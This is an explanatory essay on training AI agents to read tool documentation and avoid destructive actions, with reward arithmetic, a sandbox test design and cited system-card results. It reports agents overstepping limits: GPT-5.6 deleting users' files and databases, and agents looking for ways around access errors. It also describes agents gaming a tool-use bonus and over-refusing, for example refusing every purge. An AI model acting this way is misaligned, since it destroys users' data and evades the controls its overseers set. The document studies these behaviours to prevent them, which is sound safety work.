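Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, minus 0.02 each time it reads about a tool. Each task uses one tool. Reading raises the success rate from 0.6 to 0.9 on unfamiliar tools and doesn't change it on familiar ones. Let *u* be the share of tasks with an unfamiliar tool. Compared with never reading, always reading changes the average reward by 0.3*u* − 0.02, while reading only about unfamiliar tools raises it by 0.28*u*.

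| Share of tasks with an unfamiliar tool | Gain from always reading | Gain from reading only about unfamiliar tools |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| 5% | −0.005 | 0.014 |

Applied to a whole set of training tasks, the break-even rule implies that always reading first is worthwhile only if more than about 6.7% of the tasks use unfamiliar tools. Developers who train agents mostly on common commands could therefore discourage reading unintentionally.

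Reading selectively helps whatever share of the tools is unfamiliar, but the agent has to recognise which ones are. It doesn't have to be very good at this. If it recognises only half of the unfamiliar tools and needlessly reads up on a tenth of the familiar ones, it still gains about 0.005 when 5% of the tools are unfamiliar.

The training method can discourage agents from reading first. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the agent attempts each task several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Many versions then divide the difference by the group's standard deviation, which can make a tiny penalty for reading count as much as a failed task.

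For example, suppose an agent makes eight attempts at a task with a familiar tool, reads in four of them and succeeds in all eight. The scores are 0.98 with reading and 1.00 without, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.01 turns them into −1 and +1. With an unfamiliar tool, suppose all four attempts with reading succeed and two of the four without it do. The attempts with reading then get about +0.56, and those without average −0.56. Training therefore discourages reading about the familiar tool more strongly than it encourages reading about the unfamiliar one, and far more tasks use familiar tools. It could discourage always reading even when 10% of tasks use unfamiliar tools, although always reading earns a higher average raw score at that share. Developers can limit this by dropping groups in which nearly every attempt succeeds, as Fan and colleagues did.

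An agent that never reads can't discover that reading helps. Fan and colleagues found that behaviour their model never tried received no training signal. If an agent reads in 1% of its attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts include at least one in which it reads. Developers might therefore use imitation to make reading more common before they start reinforcement learning.

Finally, a score based only on finished tasks doesn't measure damage. An agent that ran `recordkeep purge` and lost the company's backups would still get full marks if it finished the task. Suppose the score also deducts 1 for damage, and reading prevents damage in 10% of the tasks with unfamiliar tools. If those tasks are 5% of the total, always reading breaks even. With a deduction of 5, it raises the average score by 0.02.

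### Learning when to look

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches an agent to gather information only when the benefit outweighs the penalty. The agent had to answer a question from a data file without knowing which characters separated and quoted the values, or how many lines to skip at the top. The file's name gave clues to these properties. The agent could test one of them or run its code to see whether it worked. Each test or run reduced the final reward by an amount that varied between tasks.

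The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 1,400 of these tasks. Before training, the agent always tested at least one property before running any code, and after training it still did so, even when running code was cheaper. The average number of tests fell from 2.67 to 2.13 per task, but the agent had not learned when to skip testing.

The researchers also gave the agent estimates of how likely each format was, which came from a tiny separate model that was right about 67% of the time. With these estimates, the agent tested first more often when failed code carried a large penalty and less often when the penalty was small. The agent trained with estimates earned a slightly higher reward than the one trained without them, 0.268 compared with 0.259.

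For reading, the equivalent estimate would be the chance that the agent remembers a tool correctly. The model's own confidence is a poor guide until someone corrects it. On factual questions, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of about 62 percentage points. Ding and colleagues reduced the gap to about 3 points by rescaling the confidence using results on other questions. A harness could do the same for tools by recording how often the agent's confident calls are wrong, but the correction might not work for a kind of tool the agent has never used.

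*Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) gives examples in which training led an agent to inspect more in one game and less in another. In a game about stocking a shop, the untrained agent committed to a plan early and later could not afford its best item, while the trained agent examined all eight items before planning. In the other game, both agents identified the same leading candidate after a few inspections. The untrained agent paid 134 to inspect all 14 candidates and finished with −40.71. The trained agent stopped after eight, having paid 27, and finished with 66.29. These are selected examples, so they show that training can produce either improvement but not how often it does.

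### Paying for the action itself

A simpler idea is to give the agent a bonus each time it opens the documentation. Fan and colleagues tested a bonus for a different action: making a new kind of call that ran successfully and was not read-only. They used Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small model that can operate a desktop by clicking or by calling MCP tools.

Within 23 training steps, the share of spreadsheet tasks in which the agent used a tool rose from 3% to 33%. Its accuracy on tasks outside the training set did not improve. The calls nearly always ran without an error, but all 23 attempts to find and replace text by pattern failed to have the intended effect, as did all 16 format conversions. The server could report success even when nothing had changed.

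Putting tool documentation in the prompt also made the agent call the suggested tools about three times as often, again without improving accuracy. The researchers conclude that the model needs better examples of how the tools behave, not a different reward. They trained each configuration only once, and a larger model might make better use of the documentation.

A bonus for reading would probably have a similar weakness, because the agent could collect it by opening any page. Fan and colleagues excluded read-only and repeated calls from their bonus to prevent this kind of exploitation. If reading improves results, rewarding good results should also reinforce reading without a separate bonus, as long as the agent already reads sometimes.

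### Opening a page and ignoring it

An agent may open the right page and then make the same call it would have made without reading it. A researcher counting look-ups would still record this as reading before first use.

Agents show a similar gap when they check their own work. Luo, Wei and colleagues found that ten terminal agents checked a complete solution in 99.53% of cases. The checks revealed only 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired fewer than half of those. When a check showed no error, the solution was correct only 51.52% of the time.

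*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) trains agents to act on the evidence they have gathered. The training uses a simulator that calculates, after every step, which answers the evidence still supports. Before each action, the agent lists the answers it considers possible, and the simulator scores the list. The trained agent learned to act on its list, but its steps were no more informative than the untrained model's, even though the training also rewarded informative steps. Training an agent to use what it reads may therefore not teach it to look for the right page.

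Researchers can detect ignored documentation by changing one decisive line. For `recordkeep purge`, the manual page could contain either of these lines:

```
Version A: Backups are not affected.
Version B: Also deletes every backup that contains a purged record.
```

The test would work as follows:

1. Run the agent in a sandbox until it has opened the page but has not yet run the purge.
2. Make two copies of the session that differ only in this line, and make the sandboxed program match each version.
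3. Continue each copy 50 times, because the model's answers vary.
4. Record the first action that changes something. Count how often the agent purges without copying the backups or asking the user.

If the agent purges in 48 of 50 runs with version A and 47 of 50 with version B, it read the warning but didn't heed it. If it purges in only 5 of the version B runs, the warning changed its behaviour. With 50 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is at most 10 percentage points, so a small difference could be due to chance.

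When two copies of a tool's documentation differ in one line to test whether an agent reads it, that line should describe an effect of the tool, such as whether it makes backups. An agent might notice that a flag has been renamed because the old name causes an error, and still ignore a sentence about backups. A third copy with an irrelevant line changed would show how much the agent's behaviour varies by chance.

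### Tasks that make reading worthwhile

The reward example and the test suggest what the training tasks should contain.

| Feature | Example | What the agent could learn without it |
|---|---|---|
| Names and flags that change between tasks | `--before` includes the given date in one task and excludes it in another | To memorise the training tools |
| Familiar tools that work as usual | An ordinary `git status` | To read before every command |
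| Documentation that sometimes reveals a costly effect | The purge deletes backups in half of the tasks | To ignore the warning, or to refuse every purge |
| A score for the final state, including side effects | The program compares the records, backups and sent messages with the expected state | To finish the task whatever the damage |

The tools should change between tasks, because a model trained for long on the same ones can memorise them. Ding and colleagues expect the same problem with factual questions, where a model is more likely to memorise answers than to learn how reliable its knowledge is. Some of the altered tools should be familiar programs in which one option has a new meaning, so that the agent learns to read first even when it is confident that it remembers the tool.

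The scoring program should inspect the files and records themselves, since a tool can report success when it has done nothing. The score should count both completion and damage, because an agent can avoid all damage by doing nothing.

Developers also need to test the agent on tools that they left out of training. These tools should differ in more than name, for instance by having a README instead of a manual page. Gains on the training tasks may not carry over to other tasks. In a run without the bonus, Fan and colleagues raised the success rate on their 74 training tasks from 55.8% to 72.9%, but found no clear change on the other 235.

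This training has to happen away from real systems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that an agent in training explores actions nobody anticipated, and might repeat an irreversible one thousands of times. It recommends using a sandboxed copy, a simulated service or a dry-run mode. A sandboxed copy is the safest choice for unfamiliar tools, because a faulty dry run makes real changes.

Training an agent to read achieves little if the documentation is missing or wrong. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) improves the documentation instead of the model. An agent tries the tools on training tasks, and a language model rewrites the tools' descriptions based on what worked and what failed. The agent then uses the new descriptions on other tasks.

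### OpenAI's training against destructive actions

The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. During reinforcement learning for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent if it did not revert them.

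GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.76 on a test of avoiding destructive actions, compared with 0.66, 0.70 and 0.75 for three earlier coding models. The gain over its immediate predecessor was only 0.01, and the models differ in other ways, so the scores do not show what effect the training had. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training and a new instruction in Codex CLI to clarify conflicting edits with the user.

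OpenAI tried to use training in place of such instructions for GPT-5.6. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares the new models with GPT-5.5 on a test in which the agent must complete a task without overwriting a user's changes.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
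| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Sol, the largest of the new models, may have scored lower partly because OpenAI had tested earlier models with extra cautionary instructions and then removed them. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi welcomed the move from prompting to training but thought the result looked noticeably worse. The gap between the two columns shows why a training score should include completion.

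Soon after the release, users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, explained that in most of the cases OpenAI investigated, the agent had full access to the machine without a sandbox (quoted in Willison, 2026). It tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* adds that developers had reported losing entire production databases.

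Training an agent not to revert a user's edits evidently did not prevent this different mistake. Reading a manual might not have prevented it either, since the commands for deleting a folder are familiar. Printing the value of `$HOME` just before the deletion would have been more useful.

According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained its next flagship, Astra, to be careful with consequential actions and to follow a policy on when to ask for confirmation. In a broader test, which used simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, Astra took destructive actions in 0.0% of cases without seeing the policy, compared with 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the policy in the prompt, the rate was 0.0% for both models.

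OpenAI also built tests after training to see whether the training carried over to new situations. In one, where the agent met a barrier such as an access error, Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs and Sol in 64%. This is evidence that training can make an agent more cautious in situations it has not practised. But an agent can pass all of these tests by asking the user or by holding back, and OpenAI did not report whether its models read about a tool before they used it.
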